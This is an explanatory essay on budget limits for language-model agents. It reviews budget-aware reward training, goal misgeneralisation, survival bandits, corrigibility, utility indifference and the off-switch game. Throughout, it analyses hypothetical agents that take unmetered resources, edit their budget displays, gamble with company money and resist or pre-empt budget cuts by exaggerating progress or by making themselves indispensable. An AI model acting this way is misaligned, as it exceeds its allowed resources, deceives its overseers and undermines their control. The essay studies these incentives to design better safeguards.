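*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, applies these ideas to agents built on language models. The team trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion (4B) and 9 billion (9B) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

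Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. The budget limited the agent's steps, its tokens or its API calls, which are requests that its code makes to an app. One step can contain several API calls. The other tests used BabyAI, where the agent navigates a grid of rooms and objects through text, and the budget limited its turns. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of model, environment and resource, using six different budgets for each policy. The prompt stated the total budget at the start, and the environment reported the remaining budget after every turn.

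The AppWorld budgets were based on the recorded spending of a model trained on task success alone. They ranged from the 1st percentile of that spending to the 90th, so the tightest budgets required the agent to work very differently.

The untrained models did poorly even though they received the same information. With 36 steps, the largest step budget tested, the 9B model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the 4B model solved 19%. These figures reflect ability as well as budgeting, because a model that can't solve a task will fail however carefully it budgets. Natural compliance is more direct evidence, and the 9B model complied in fewer than half of its runs across the range of token budgets. Training on task success alone increased the number of tasks solved within budget, but compliance remained weak.

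Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of including the budget in training. A successful run starts with a score of 1 and a failed run with 0, and each design adjusts these scores differently. The third column below gives the score for a successful run that uses 150% of its budget. The last column gives the gap, in percentage points, between the design's rate of success within budget and that of the best design at each budget, averaged across budgets.

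| Design | Effect on the score | Success at 150% of budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Subtracts up to 0.5 for the size of the overspend, and a learned penalty of up to 0.5 for overspending at all | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | Gives 0 to any run that overspends | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Subtracts a penalty that grows from the first action | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Subtracts a smooth penalty that starts at the budget | 0.54 | 3.82 |
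| Sigmoid | Subtracts a smooth penalty that starts before the budget | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Shrinks the score for success exponentially with the overspend | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives −1 to any run that overspends | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Subtracts a learned penalty of up to 1 for overspending at all | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Cuts the run off at the budget | Cannot occur | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Subtracts up to 0.5 for the size of the overspend | 0.75 | 14.01 |

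No design, including Dual, was best at every budget. Linear-Mag probably did worst because its penalty is too mild. A successful run that overspends scores at least 0.5, while an unsuccessful run within budget scores 0, so the agent gains by overspending whenever this makes success much more likely.

### Why the most compliant agents solved fewer tasks

Gate-Neg, the flat penalty, generally produced the highest natural compliance, but it fell 6.00 points short of the best design, compared with 3.33 for Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the agent hesitate when its budget is nearly gone.

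Suppose an agent has 500 tokens left and needs one more turn to finish its task. It has a 40% chance of finishing within 500 tokens, and otherwise it will overspend. Giving up scores 0 under either design. Under Gate, continuing has an expected score of 0.4, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, which scores overspending as −1, the expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so it should give up. Under Gate-Neg, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of finishing within the limit is above 50%. An agent trained this way overspends less, but also abandons some tasks it would have finished within the limit.

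Which design is better depends on how much harm overspending would do. Gate is the better choice if a meter will stop the agent anyway, because the company loses little by letting it try to overspend. If nothing will stop the agent, the other design's extra compliance may justify a success rate a few points lower.

Trunc acts much like a meter, yet it fell 7.56 points short. The reason seems to be how the models learn. In training, a model made eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and the software compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight. Suppose two attempts succeed within budget and six overspend. Under Gate, the average is 0.25, so training encourages the two successful attempts and discourages everything the model did in the other six, including what it did after the budget had run out.

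Under Trunc, an attempt ends at the budget, so the model gets no practice in what happens afterwards. It also never has to stop by itself, because the software always stops it. As Lamb and colleagues point out, its perfect compliance during training is therefore no evidence that it has learned to stop. Training with Trunc does take less compute, since the software doesn't generate the extra steps.

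Under Gate, if all eight attempts overspend, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Dual includes a penalty that grows with the overspend, so training can still favour the attempts that overspend less. It subtracts 0.05 from an attempt that uses 110% of the budget and 0.45 from one that uses 190%. This difference in penalties probably explains why Dual did much better than Rate, which penalises all overspending at a given budget equally.

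No design made the agents comply every time. On AppWorld, perfect compliance was possible because an agent could always end the run at its first step, but most designs gave it little reason to. Under Gate, a hopeless run scores 0 whether the agent stops or overspends. Rate and Dual aim to keep overspending to 5% of runs at each budget, but both cap the learned penalty so that a successful run that overspends never scores less than a failed run within budget. Once the penalty reaches its cap, overspending can stay above 5%. On BabyAI, an agent can't end the run before completing its mission, so it could comply only by succeeding within budget.

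The ranking of the designs is uncertain because most comparisons used a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues retrained two designs from different random starting points, the results for Linear-Mag differed by around ten points at some budgets, and those for Sigmoid-Gate by a few. The 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate therefore means very little. The broader finding that training with a penalty helps is better supported, because it held for the stronger designs across both model sizes and all resources.

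### How the trained agents saved resources

Besides stopping earlier, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual put more API calls into each step when their budget was smaller, so they could do more work within the limit. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. Agents trained with the other three methods also generally used more steps and tokens on harder tasks and when the stated budget was larger.

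This behaviour carried over to new situations. The AppWorld agents adjusted to budgets they hadn't practised with, and to harder tasks in unfamiliar apps. Without further training, they also performed better than the untrained models on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and messages. These results are encouraging, though ASTRA used the same programming interface and budget wording as AppWorld.

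Lamb and colleagues also put advice in the prompt, such as telling the model to combine several API calls in one step. They didn't test the advice and the training separately, so the results reflect both. The models were small, so we can't tell from these results how well a much larger model would keep to a budget without special training.

### Models that divide a budget

The agents in that study divided their own budgets among their steps. A company may also use a learned allocator, a trained model that sets how much of a budget each task, step or sub-agent receives.

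In the simplest case, a model sets its own token budget. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to predict how many tokens a question needs and then answer at about that length. This can reduce waste on easy questions, but it doesn't impose an external limit.

In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models that assign work to several agents. They compared an orchestrator, which directs the agents in real time, with a planner, which draws up a plan for them. The planner made better use of agents working at the same time. It also allocated work better when it was told explicitly what each agent could do, particularly when some agents were weak. Its allocation therefore depends on that information being true. A sub-agent that overstated its abilities might receive more work, and with it a larger share of the budget.

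Ye and Tan observe that this research measures how well models allocate, and doesn't provide a way to govern them. A hard limit on the total provides some control, but it doesn't check what each share is for. Suppose the research agent has $45 to divide among its sub-agents:

| Sub-agent | Intended division | Another division |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | $20 | $5 |
| Analyst | $15 | $3 |
| Writer | $10 | $2 |
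| Helper that opens accounts with outside providers | $0 | $35 |
| Total | $45 | $45 |

A meter that checks only the total would accept both divisions. In the second, the agent spends most of the company's money on getting more resources. The company could prevent this by capping each share separately, or by withholding the permissions that the helper would need.

Within a single task, a limit on total tokens also doesn't determine how to use them. *BOSS* (2026) describes a method that caps each call to a model so that the total can't exceed a token budget. *BOSS* notes that the budget alone doesn't settle whether to use the remaining tokens for another attempt, for comparing the existing answers, or not at all, so the method needs a separate procedure to decide.

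### What these experiments leave out

The experiments by Lamb and colleagues provide good evidence about waste but little about restraint. The researchers always told the agent its true balance. The meter counted every use of the budgeted resource, so the agent couldn't get more of it without drawing down its budget. The agent also couldn't acquire anything from outside, because the remaining budget only ever changed by going down as the agent spent it.

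Each agent also had only one budgeted resource. Under a step budget, its reasoning tokens did not count. An agent doing real work might have to keep to limits on money, tokens and time at once, and could save one by using more of another.

A tester could change these conditions one at a time. The tester could tell an agent that it has 10 steps left when it has 20, and see which number it acts on. To test acquisition, the tester could leave the agent able to reach a second account whose use doesn't reduce the displayed balance. The tester could also store the budget in a file the agent can edit. Keeping to the limit in all these tests would be much better evidence of restraint than merely finishing within 36 steps.

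### Why compliance may not become restraint

Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour, so an agent can learn a goal that leads to the intended behaviour during training but not afterwards. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent from Section 2 that collected keys and ignored the chests is an example.

Another comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to avoid enemies and reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually missed the coin. During training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward.

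A good score can hide this mistake. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, and the trained agent would run straight past a coin. Its score therefore didn't show that it had learned to look for coins. Similarly, a high rate of natural compliance doesn't show why an agent complies.

An agent trained to keep to its budget could have learned the intended rule, which is to use no more than it was given. It could also have learned one of several other rules that would have earned the same reward:

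| Rule the agent might have learned | Where this differs from restraint |
|---|---|
| Keep the displayed balance from falling below zero | The agent can edit the display |
| Use little of whatever the meter counts | An outside provider offers tokens that the meter doesn't count |
| Follow the latest message about the budget | A web page says "Your budget is now $500" |

The trained agents combined their API calls, which fits the second rule. The budget counted steps, so they did more in each step. The prompt advised this, so they did nothing wrong. But an agent that has learned to use fewer counted steps has no obvious reason to avoid a resource that nobody counts.

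This doesn't show that the agents learned the wrong rule. The CoinRun agent could learn only from pictures and rewards, whereas a language model already knows a lot about budgets and can read an instruction to stay strictly within one. The model may well understand that an unapproved account breaks the spirit of the instruction, but the budget experiments didn't test whether it would act on that understanding.

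More varied training may help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never seen one. Developers training an agent to keep to a budget could similarly include free trials, stray passwords and editable limits, and penalise the agent for using them. But they can penalise only what they detect, so the agent might learn to avoid taking resources only when someone can detect it. The CoinRun result gives some hope that it would learn the broader rule, but a new coin position is a much simpler change than a new way around a budget.

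An agent could also learn to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do. A research agent could, for example, ask its manager whether to use a free trial. But it would first have to notice that the trial might bear on its budget, and an agent that has only dealt with metered resources may see the trial as just another source of data.

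## How does a limit change what the agent wants?

An agent that knows about a free trial or an exposed password has more reason to use it when its limit is tighter. The shadow price, which is the agent's gain from one more unit of budget, measures how strong that reason is.

### The price of one more dollar

In the earlier illustration, the research agent's chance of producing a good report with b dollars was P(b) = 1 − e<sup>−b/20</sup>. Money always helps at least a little, so the agent spends up to its limit, B. The shadow price λ is then the slope of the curve at B:

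λ = P′(B) = e<sup>−B/20</sup> / 20

At a limit of $50, this is 0.082/20, or about 0.004. At $10, it is 0.607/20, or about 0.030. One more dollar is therefore worth about seven times as much to the agent under the tighter limit. (This is also the price that constrained training aims for.)

The limit also affects how much the agent would risk. The last column below shows the highest chance of getting caught and losing the whole job that the agent would accept to get a free trial worth $50.

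| Limit | Chance of success | Value of one more dollar | Value of the trial | Risk the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.39 | 0.030 | 0.56 | 59% |
| $25 | 0.71 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 27% |
| $50 | 0.92 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 7.6% |
| $100 | 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

An agent that counts opening an unapproved account as a loss of 0.10 would not open the trial account with a limit of $50, but would with a limit of $10. The switch happens at about $44. A company that lowers the limit as a precaution could therefore lead an agent to break a rule it had been following.

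This happens only if the agent values success above the rule and has some way to get more. In this example, no amount of money can add more than 1 to the agent's score, so an agent that counted a breach as a loss of 1 would never open the account. If the agent's permissions keep it from reaching any outside provider, a high shadow price leads only to a worse report. It's safer to close the other routes to money and compute before tightening a budget.

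The shadow price also measures only the value of the next dollar. If the report depends on a data set that costs $80 and the agent has $50, one more dollar is worth nothing, but another $30 could be worth a great deal. A company that tested its agent with small increases would wrongly conclude that the agent had no reason to want more money.

### When running out ends the task

A limit can also change how an agent uses the money it already has. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this with a model called a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the survival version, each payoff R changes the agent's budget b, and the game ends if the budget reaches zero:

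b<sub>t</sub> = b<sub>t−1</sub> + max(−b<sub>t−1</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>)

The second term means that an agent with $10 can lose no more than $10, even if its action costs $100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, like that of shareholders who can lose their investment but don't owe the company's debts. The principal may still have to pay the other $90.

The agent tries to maximise its total payoff over a fixed number of rounds, with losses clipped in this way. Nobody tells it to seek or avoid risk, but it has a reason to gamble, because clipping limits how much a large loss lowers its total, and a reason to be cautious, because it forfeits all later payoffs if it runs out of money.

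The model fits an agent that trades or runs a small business better than it fits the research agent, whose $50 only goes down. But the budget doesn't have to be money. In the main example, it is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves if it falls to zero. The assistant can give three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average if satisfaction is 10 and losses stop there |
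|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant picks the very detailed answer when it has one reply left and satisfaction is at 10, because a loss of 100 is then no worse for it than a loss of 10. When satisfaction is low but a long conversation lies ahead, it asks for more detail until the user is patient enough to forgive a mistake. Once satisfaction is well above 20, it picks the moderate answer, which is best on average.

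Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent whose budget could cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round simply chooses the action with the best average payoff. With a small budget, it may instead choose whichever action is most likely to keep it in the game for another round. It is sure to do so if that action raises its chance of surviving the round, compared with any alternative, by at least

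(ε + v<sub>max</sub> − v<sub>min</sub>) / v<sub>max</sub>

Here ε is the payoff the agent gives up this round by playing safe, and v<sub>max</sub> and v<sub>min</sub> are the most and the least the remaining rounds could be worth to an agent still in the game. When many rounds remain, v<sub>max</sub> is large and v<sub>max</sub> − v<sub>min</sub> is usually small by comparison, so even a slight improvement in survival is enough. A similar theorem covers the chance of surviving to the end.

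The last theorem shows that an agent with a small budget near the end of the game can prefer the action with the best good outcomes, however bad its bad outcomes are. In the final round, it always does if that action's advantage on good outcomes is larger than the agent's remaining budget.

### What the experiments found

Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the best strategies for the assistant, for a randomly generated problem with ten actions, and for a game with two coins. As expected, the first two showed gambling in short games, and caution that gave up reward in long ones when the budget was small. In the coin game, a silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The silver coin is safer and better on average, so the only reason to flip the golden one is that somebody else pays the debt.

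They also tried the coin game on five language models, giving each a budget of $1 and asking it to maximise its expected returns. With three rounds, the reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) all started with the golden coin, while two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the silver coin. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly without thinking.

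The golden coin is the correct first choice in the short game. As o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated, a player who starts with it and then plays well has an expected final balance of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. But those figures leave out the debts. If a principal has to pay them, the same strategy leaves the player and principal with a combined average of only $1.25, compared with $4 for flipping the silver coin three times.

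This was an informal test on models from 2025, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. The answers also vary in how much reasoning they show. Claude chose the golden coin without giving a figure. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss against a player who had only $1, so it reached the right answer without accounting for limited liability. The test shows that some models can find the gamble when a prompt sets out the rules, but it doesn't show that agents doing real work look for such gambles.

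The coin game also shows that extra budget can make such an agent worse off by its own measure. In the last round, a player with less than $8 gambles and loses its whole stake half the time, so each extra dollar staked lowers its expected gain from that round by 50 cents.

### Gambling with the company's money

The research agent could face a similar choice. It has $5 left, and its report is worthless without a data set that costs $10. It also has access to a trading account in the company's name. One trade has a 40% chance of gaining $5 and a 60% chance of losing $25, of which the company would have to pay $20.

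An agent that cares only about the report takes the trade, because this raises its chance of success from 0 to 40%. The company loses $13 on average from the trade itself. It would be better off keeping its $5 unless the report were worth more than $42.50. If the company gave the agent another $5 instead, the report would only have to be worth more than $10. (This example adds a target to the survival bandit, which makes gambling more attractive still, because $5 is no more use to the agent than nothing.)

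A penalty for losing $25 wouldn't help in the survival-bandit model, because the agent ignores any loss beyond its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead. For example, if satisfaction is at 10 and the assistant has one reply left, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral outcome would make it ask for more detail. This works only if some action can't lead to the bad outcome. They also suggest having the agent plan further ahead. In one of their comparisons, the agent stopped choosing the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

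For money, a simpler remedy may be a meter that reserves the most a transaction could lose. It would block this trade, because the agent has $5 and the trade could lose $25. The company would still have to withhold permission for any transaction whose possible loss it can't calculate. The theorems assume one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so they are a better guide to the direction of the incentive than to its size.

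### Why an agent might resist a cut

The manager can also change the research agent's limit during the job. Cutting it to zero would stop the agent from doing anything, which amounts to a shutdown. Budgets are therefore a question of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct, restrict or stop it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that a corrigible agent must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any agents it creates are corrigible. A corrigible research agent would therefore accept a budget cut, report its spending honestly, tell the manager if the meter stopped counting, and never give a helper money that the manager couldn't take back.

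An agent that cares only about the report has reason to prevent cuts to its budget. A cut from $50 to $10 would lower its chance of success from 0.92 to 0.39. If it knew the cut was coming, it would spend up to $40 to prevent it, since it would still have at least $10 left. Even if the chance of a cut were 10%, preventing it would be worth almost $10.

It could do this without tampering with the meter, by paying suppliers in advance or exaggerating how close the report is to completion. Clark points out that an agent can also make people less likely to override it without reducing their power to do so, for example by becoming indispensable. The research agent might arrange its work so that the report would be useless until the last dollar was spent. Any cut would then waste everything the company had already spent.

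Soares and colleagues expect that a capable agent penalised for obstructing cuts to its allocation would search for kinds of obstruction that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to resist cuts.

### Compensating the agent for a cut

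One way to remove the incentive is to make the agent indifferent to the cut. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this for an AI system whose overseers keep a detonator ready in case it turns on them. The system would otherwise have a reason to seize the explosives or control the person holding the detonator. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the idea more generally as a switch that changes which utility function (scores for outcomes) an AI system pursues. The system should want to keep the switch, but not to press it or prevent anyone from pressing it. Making the cut to the research agent corresponds to pressing the switch.

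Soares and colleagues analyse a model with three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. If they haven't pressed it, the agent's score is U<sub>N</sub>, which measures its normal task. If they have, its score is U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, plus a compensation f that depends on the first action, a:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; a]

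In the budget version, U<sub>N</sub> is the chance of success with $50 (0.9179) and U<sub>S</sub> is the chance of success with $10 (0.3935). The compensation is the difference, about 0.52. It is added to the agent's score, so the company doesn't pay anything. The agent now expects a score of about 0.92 whether or not the manager cuts the budget.

The compensation has to be the right size. If it were 0.30, the agent would expect 0.69 after a cut and would try to prevent one. If it were 0.70, the agent would expect 1.09 and might visibly waste money to provoke a cut. The right amount also changes during the job. If the agent found a free source of data that raised its chance of success to 0.95 with $50 and 0.80 with $10, the compensation would have to fall to 0.15.

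With the correct compensation, the agent won't accept even a slightly worse report to make a cut less likely. It also has a reason to work well after a cut, since the compensation doesn't depend on what it does afterward. But Soares and colleagues show that before the button is pressed, such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it, which leads to two serious flaws.

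In the first case, the research agent is about to create a helper and could spend $1 to make sure it will obey a later cut. Otherwise, the helper would keep spending after a cut, which the designers score at −5.

| | Helper obeys a cut | Helper ignores a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score without a cut | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Expected score after a cut, before compensation | 0.36 | −5.00 |
| Compensation | 0.55 | 5.92 |
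| Expected score after a cut, with compensation | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The compensation rises to cover whatever damage the uncontrolled helper would do, so the agent saves its dollar. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would do this no matter how small the saving or how bad the damage.

They call the second flaw managing the news. In their example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, and the agent scores 10. The compensation makes the shutdown case worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected score from 5 to 10.

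The research agent could do the same with an expert it has emailed. The report has a 0.98 chance of success if the expert replies and a 0.86 chance if not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 0.92. The agent could trigger a cut by setting off the company's overspending alarm whenever the expert fails to reply. This would raise its expected score to 0.98 without improving the report. An agent that couldn't trigger a cut directly might commit itself to doing something alarming after bad news, so that people would make the cut.

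Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the second flaw, but they consider the first harder. Telling the agent to put its helpers' obedience above everything else wouldn't work, because it might then spend a fortune repeatedly checking on them. It is also hard to define what shutting down requires, for example when an agent is halfway through putting up a building. A budget cut raises similar questions, such as whether the agent must cancel orders it has already placed.

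One advantage of budgets here is that the company can cut off the agent's helpers itself, whatever the agent prefers, if every helper's spending passes through the company's meter. The first flaw matters again once the agent can start a helper whose spending the company doesn't meter.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept a cut

Utility indifference at best makes an agent neutral about correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an agent would want to leave the decision to a person. In the game, a robot tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide.

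The research agent has the same options when its manager considers taking back $40. It could spend the money before the manager decides, give it up, or wait for the decision. It believes there is an 80% chance that spending the money on the report would leave the company $10 better off than using it elsewhere, and a 20% chance that it would leave the company $20 worse off, perhaps because another project needs the money more. The manager knows which is true.

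| What the agent does | Expected gain to the company |
|---|---|
| Spends the $40 before the manager can decide | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $4 |
| Gives up the $40 | $0 |
| Lets the manager decide | 0.8 × $10 = $8 |

Waiting for the manager's decision is best because the manager stops the spending only when it would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. The agent can then infer from a cut that it was wrong about what the company needed.

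But if the manager makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth $8 − $12e, which exceeds $4 only when e is below one third. If the agent were 98% sure that spending the money was right, it would wait only for a manager who was wrong less than about 4% of the time, and if it were certain, it would wait only for one who was never wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

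Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is how much the robot gains by waiting. π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how sharply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most from deferring when it is unsure and the human responds closely to how good the action is. According to the paper, deference isn't always right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

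An agent defers more if its designers make it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it also becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The research agent would have to ask its manager about ordinary purchases that it could have judged for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The result is more general, but a designer would still have to find out what the agent believes and how often its manager makes mistakes.

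A more basic objection is that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Before the off-switch game appeared, Soares and colleagues described a system designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, and study the question carefully, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, if the research agent treated finished reports as the only evidence of what the company wanted, it might conclude that a cut to its allocation was the manager's mistake.

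Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot learns about human preferences only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. A research agent that can read the company's accounts has another source, so it could protect its $40 first and then check whether the other project needed the money.

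One could also treat a cut as a command, not only as evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who sends the robot a shutdown instruction along with preferences over its actions. This is closer to how managers set budgets, since they often cut them without explaining why. The robot in this model can still block the shutdown, so the command ensures shutdown only if the robot's preferences give it enough weight.

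### Asking for more

An agent that needs more money can ask for it, and most companies would want it to. But if the manager always says yes, the limit no longer restricts the agent. Economists call a similar problem the soft budget constraint. János Kornai coined the term for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could overspend because they expected the state to rescue them. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the problem's causes and effects, including in market economies, and compares it with other commitment problems.

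This is only an analogy, because an AI agent doesn't have a firm's workers, owners or political allies. Kornai's "soft budget constraint" also differs from a soft limit, which an agent can exceed by itself. A prepaid card that declines at $50 is a hard limit, but the agent still has a soft budget constraint if its manager tops up the card whenever it asks.

A manager who makes a sensible decision on each request may still end up approving all of them. Suppose a report is worth $55 to the company and everyone expects it to cost $50, but it will actually cost $70. Once the agent has spent $50, the manager can pay another $20 and get the report, or refuse and get nothing. Paying is the better choice, although the company would never have started the job if it had known the full cost. An agent that foresees this has little reason to plan to finish within $50.

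If the manager grants every request and the agent counts the delay as a loss of 0.001 for each extra dollar, the agent will keep asking for more until it reaches about $78, the same amount as when spending itself carried that penalty. This total is the same whether the original limit is $10 or $50.

Easy approval also removes the agent's reason to consult the manager in the off-switch game. Waiting for the manager was worth $8 because the manager would stop a bad purchase. If the manager approves everything, waiting is worth $4, the same as spending without permission, so even a small delay makes asking worse. Reviewers who see many requests may gradually start approving them all. Anthropic's testers approved more and more of the dangerous commands they saw.

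The company could refuse every request, but it would lose useful information. The first limit was probably a guess, and a request can reveal that the job is harder than expected, that a supplier has raised its prices, or that the agent is stuck. Foster describes a budget as something an agent must reason about, and thinks an agent might reasonably use more for a valuable goal. If several agents share a company's money, requests can also help the company direct it to the jobs where another dollar would achieve the most.

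A request is informative only if the agent knows what it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BAGEN* that at every step an agent should predict upper and lower bounds on the budget it still needs, and raise an alert when it is unlikely to finish. They tested five frontier agents in four environments and found that the stronger agents weren't reliably better at this. The correlation between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. They also report that training can improve this awareness, so agents' requests may become more useful.

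An early request is much more useful than a late one. If the agent had warned the manager after spending $10 that the report would cost $70 in total, the manager could have compared the remaining $60 with the report's $55 value and cancelled the job. But the agent has a reason to keep quiet until the company has too much invested to stop. It also has a reason to exaggerate its needs if larger requests bring in more money.

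The company can reduce both problems by requiring spending forecasts at fixed points, comparing each forecast with what the agent later spends, and having the manager reject requests for jobs that are no longer worth finishing. If the manager refuses the money but lets the job continue, the agent has the same incentive as before to look for money elsewhere. But the manager now knows which agent is short of money and can check its accounts and permissions.

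## Can an agent be built to want no more than its task needs?

An agent whose manager refuses it more money will try to get it elsewhere only if it still wants more. Several designs are meant to remove or weaken the incentive to acquire more, so that the limit isn't the only constraint on the agent.

The free trial with an outside provider is a good test of these designs because it is worth another $50 to the research agent and the company's meter doesn't count it. A design that works only while the meter counts everything adds little, because the meter would stop the agent anyway.

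### Services that finish and stop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that developers build many AI services instead of a general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Together, the services could cover as wide a range of work as a general agent.

Google's translation system, one of Drexler's examples, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and neither would a more intelligent version. Acquiring extra servers would waste effort. Drexler relies on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is best known as a warning that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals, but it also allows such a system to have a narrow goal. Drexler concludes that instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope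 and duration, and that essentially all practical tasks can be limited in both.

A company could get its market report from three such services. One takes a topic and returns 100 documents, another turns each document into a one-page summary, and a third writes the report from the summaries. Each service stops after its job and remembers nothing. If the summariser never receives a password, it can't pass one to the writer. As Drexler points out, this is true however the services encode their messages, so the company can control what goes in and out of a service without understanding how the service works.

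Drexler also expects competition to keep services narrow. Abilities that a task doesn't need cost money to train and run, so developers who optimise for cost will remove them. He writes that well-optimised components will have no spare capacity for thinking about world domination. Developers could strengthen this pressure by charging a system more for compute during training than the compute costs.

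But a task on a narrow subject can still use unlimited resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The research agent's single report has the same problem, since more money always makes success a little more likely. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the deadline and the charge for resources at least as much as on the narrowness of the task.

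The penalty for using resources could even make a service more likely to take the free trial. If developers penalise it for every token billed to the company, tokens from an outside provider carry no penalty. The company is protected because its summariser can't reach the web and has no information about the provider. This works whatever the summariser's goals are, but it limits the summariser's permissions and information rather than its goals, and it gets harder to maintain as a service needs wider access.

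Drexler recognises that services could become dangerous. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and expects someone to build the agents unless others prevent it. He imagines a system that is trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts and has permission to read and write anywhere on the internet. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by crashing a power grid.

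### Tasks that don't divide cleanly

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in reply, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but that a combination of less powerful ones is less able to compete with a single agent.

His example of a task that doesn't divide easily is writing the essay itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and changed during the writing. It isn't clear which service would hold the impression, or how that service would pass it to a separate one that writes essays. A market report is hard to divide for the same reason when a detail in the ninetieth document changes what the first ten mean.

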